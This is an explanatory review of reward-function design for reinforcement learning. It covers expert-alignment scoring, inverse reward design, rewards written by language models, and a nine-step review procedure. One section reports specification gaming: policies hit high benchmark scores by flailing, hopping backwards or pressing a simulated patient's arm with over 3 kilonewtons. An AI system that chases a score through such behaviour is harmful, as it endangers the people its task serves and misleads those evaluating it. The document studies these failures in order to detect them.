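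In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth and colleagues (2023) studied how people design reward functions by trial and error. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) cite that study as showing that people find it surprisingly hard to tune even four weights in a small problem. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues tested a way to tune weights without training an agent after each change.

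### Comparing the reward's ranking with an expert's

In their method, an expert watches pairs of recorded attempts and chooses the better one in each pair. The designer then calculates the return of both attempts under the proposed reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how often the two rankings agree:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs on which the reward and the expert agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs tied only in the expert's judgment. The score runs from −1 to 1. If the reward agrees with the expert on 12 of 15 pairs and disagrees on 3, the score is 9/15, or 0.6. If it agrees on 12, disagrees on 1 and gives equal returns to the other 2, the score is about 0.79.

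Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate. The participants set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of clips, and each participant saw 15 of them. All participants could see the return their weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient, which was updated after every change to the weights.

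The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward. Agents landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time with rewards from the group that saw the coefficient, compared with 20 per cent for the other group. People who saw the coefficient also reported a workload about 30 per cent lower, although they changed the weights nearly as often, 44 times on average compared with 50 in the other group.

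The difference in success was statistically significant (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test), but it is based on very few people. The five participants without the coefficient had an average success rate of 20 per cent, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, so one person's reward must have worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never. If one more person in that group had succeeded, its average would have doubled.

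The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight. With 148 pairs and no ties, a reward that ranks one pair wrongly still scores 0.986, even if it ranks a fatal crash above a parked car. The coefficient also can't reveal a fault that doesn't appear in any of the recorded attempts. A designer should therefore add deliberately bad attempts to the recordings and treat some ranking mistakes as unacceptable, whatever the overall score.

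Because manual tuning took so much work, the researchers also used an algorithm to find weights that agree with the expert. It maximises a smooth version of the coefficient, the average of

$$y\,\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two returns, $\alpha$ sets how sensitive the score is to the difference between them, and $y$ is 1 if the expert chose the first attempt and −1 if the expert chose the second. The function levels off for large differences, so a few comparisons that the reward cannot fit have little influence on the weights. The standard method, cross-entropy, keeps a strong pull from such comparisons.

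On Lunar Lander, the agent succeeded 70 per cent of the time with the learned weights and 50 per cent with cross-entropy, a difference that could be due to chance. It succeeded every time with the task's original reward. The new method did better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers learned only the weight on progress and left the other terms fixed. The method raised that weight from the default of 1 to 7, which cut the other terms to a seventh of their previous size relative to progress, and the average best lap fell from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds.

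### Treating the written reward as evidence

A reward that passes every check in one setting may fail in another. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the settings the designer had in mind, and be cautious elsewhere. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Its designer tested it on maps of dirt and grass and never thought about lava, so the written reward gives no useful guidance there.

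The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they are thinking of. The agent first works out how it would behave there under the written weights $\tilde w$. It summarises that behaviour as a list of average features $\tilde\phi$, such as the number of dirt and grass squares it would cross. If the true weights were $w$, the probability that the designer would write $\tilde w$ is

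$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and $Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Combining this probability with a prior (how plausible each $w$ seemed beforehand) gives a range of possible true rewards. Since $\tilde\phi$ contains no lava, the written reward doesn't narrow down the true weight on lava.

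Calculating $Z(w)$ exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. The researchers either used a random sample of those rewards or had the agent treat its own behaviour in the training environment as $\beta$ demonstrations by an expert. In the second approach, the designer's reward is a compact way of showing the agent what to do in that environment.

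The agent then samples possible true rewards and chooses a route that does well in the worst case. For example, suppose each step has a reward of −1, and the agent can take either a short route of 6 steps, two of them on lava, or a detour of 10 steps. The agent can't tell from the written reward whether a lava square is worth 5, 0 or −5.

| Value of a lava square | Return from the short route | Return from the detour |
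|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| −5 | −16 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −16 | −10 |

An agent that is uncertain about the reward but maximises the average return still crosses the lava, as it would if it took the written reward literally. Its uncertainty changes its route only if it also plans cautiously. An agent that compares the routes by their worst-case returns takes the detour.

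Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on grid maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. Agents that used inverse reward design crossed lava less often than agents that took the reward literally, even when the agents had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. Both kinds of agent did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

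In another test, the robot had two sensors whose readings always matched during training, but one of them misidentified lava as the target. The written reward used only that sensor. A reward based on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the cautious agent went to a target that both sensors identified.

Inverse reward design also applies to penalty weights. In the one-torque model, every weight up to 1 leads to full torque, so an agent using the method would learn the same thing from a written weight of 0.9 as from 0.5. If the robot later had to climb a slope where those weights favoured different gaits, the agent would have reason to ask the designer which weight was right.

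The cautious agent avoids anything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked. For example, a robot that had never seen gold would walk around it. The method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. It assumes that designers make independent mistakes, but real designers may all tend to forget the same things. The tests used randomly chosen or preset rewards instead of ones written by people, and the repeated planning limits the method to small problems.

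### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error in reward design. In *Eureka* (2024), Ma and colleagues gave a language model the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and asked it to write several reward functions as programs. Their system trained a policy on each one and kept the reward function whose policy did best at the task. It then showed the model how the value of each part of that function changed during training, and the model wrote a new set.

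*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) illustrates the loop with a robot arm that has to press a button. The model wrote eight rewards, all of which ran without errors. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. A designer who accepted the first reward that ran could have ended up with either.

The study introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs different versions of this loop under the same conditions, and uses it to compare six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Five methods trained 40 policies per search, eight in each of five rounds, while the sixth trained only four. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks. It keeps several populations of rewards and combines the better ones instead of revising a single winner. The other methods performed similarly to one another.

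The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices on nine of the tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- using the saved policy that had scored highest under its own reward, instead of the last one
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- judging rewards by how often the policy succeeded at the task
- showing the model the last four turns of its conversation

Many plausible additions, including several of the researchers' own, had small or uncertain effects. With 30 comparisons, about one would probably look helpful by chance even if none worked, so the list of four may include one that doesn't help.

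With 16 rewards in total, revising over several rounds worked better than writing them all at once on only three of ten robot-arm tasks, and it made little difference on the other seven. The researchers suspect that the model mostly adjusts the weights in later rounds and rarely changes the reward's structure.

In the same study, revision did not bring the generated rewards closer to the benchmark's hand-written ones, and rewards that were closer did not produce better policies. Designers therefore have to test the behaviour a generated reward produces, because they can't judge the reward by how much it resembles a trusted one.

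Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards in these comparisons, so the results might differ with another language model. The benchmarks are public, so they may have been in Claude Opus 5's training data.

### High scores from bad behaviour

Most of these methods select rewards by a score that comes with the benchmark, so they inherit any fault in that score. To check for this, two people watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated whether each robot completed its task and whether it did so naturally. They also rated 67 policies for a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl. Nine of these earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, with some of the robots flailing wildly.

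That reference reward already includes a factor for low control effort, which evidently didn't prevent the flailing. The researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained policies. The reference reward is therefore at least partly at fault, and a better search would only find such behaviour more reliably.

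A robot built to scratch a patient's itch gave a more worrying result than an odd gait. Its policy scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram load. No patient would accept this force, and the policy scored poorly on the benchmark's separate reward based on human preferences.

Both raters were authors of the study and knew its purpose, but not which method had produced each clip. They agreed well on whether a robot had completed its task (correlation 0.83) but less well on whether it looked natural (0.54). There are too few ratings to estimate how often generated rewards fail. But the backward-hopping robot and the force on the patient's arm are problems that can be recognised without fine judgement, and either is enough to show that a high score can hide a serious fault.

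A video wouldn't have shown the force. The raters' judgements of completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on the robot-arm tasks, where success is easy to see, but only 0.36 on the patient-care tasks. Some methods replace the benchmark score with the judgement of a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model judged poor policies about as well as people did, but on the best policies its ratings differed from the benchmark score by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for the human raters. Both human and model judges need measurements such as force and speed as well as images.

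### A review procedure

1. Write down the outcomes that matter, with their units, before looking at the reward. Match every term in the reward to one of them, and label any term without a match as shaping. Look for outcomes that no term measures.
2. Record the discount factor, step length, time limit and termination rules with the reward. The junction example shows that a time limit alone can change how many successes offset a crash.
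3. Calculate the returns of a competent attempt, doing nothing, an early failure, and an attempt that goes well until it causes serious harm. If the order is wrong, fix the reward before training.
4. Calculate how many successes offset one serious failure, and compare this with the risk that people accept. If the necessary penalty is too large to learn from, raise it gradually or set a limit on failures.
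5. Ask someone who knows the task to rank pairs of recorded attempts, including some deliberately bad ones. Find out why the reward disagrees with them on any pair, starting with those where the mistake would be most harmful.
6. Sweep the penalty weights with several random seeds, and repeat the most promising settings with a second learning algorithm and a longer training run. If the reward works with only one algorithm, it may be overfitted.
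7. Watch the highest-scoring policies as well as the failures, with forces, speeds and energy use on the screen. For any bad behaviour, compare its return with the return from the same attempt without it, to find out whether the reward or the training is at fault.
8. Write down the reason for each change to the reward. Keep some test settings out of the tuning process, and use them only to check the final version.
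9. List the conditions in which the reward was tested. When the robot meets something outside that list, have it slow down, stop or ask for help.
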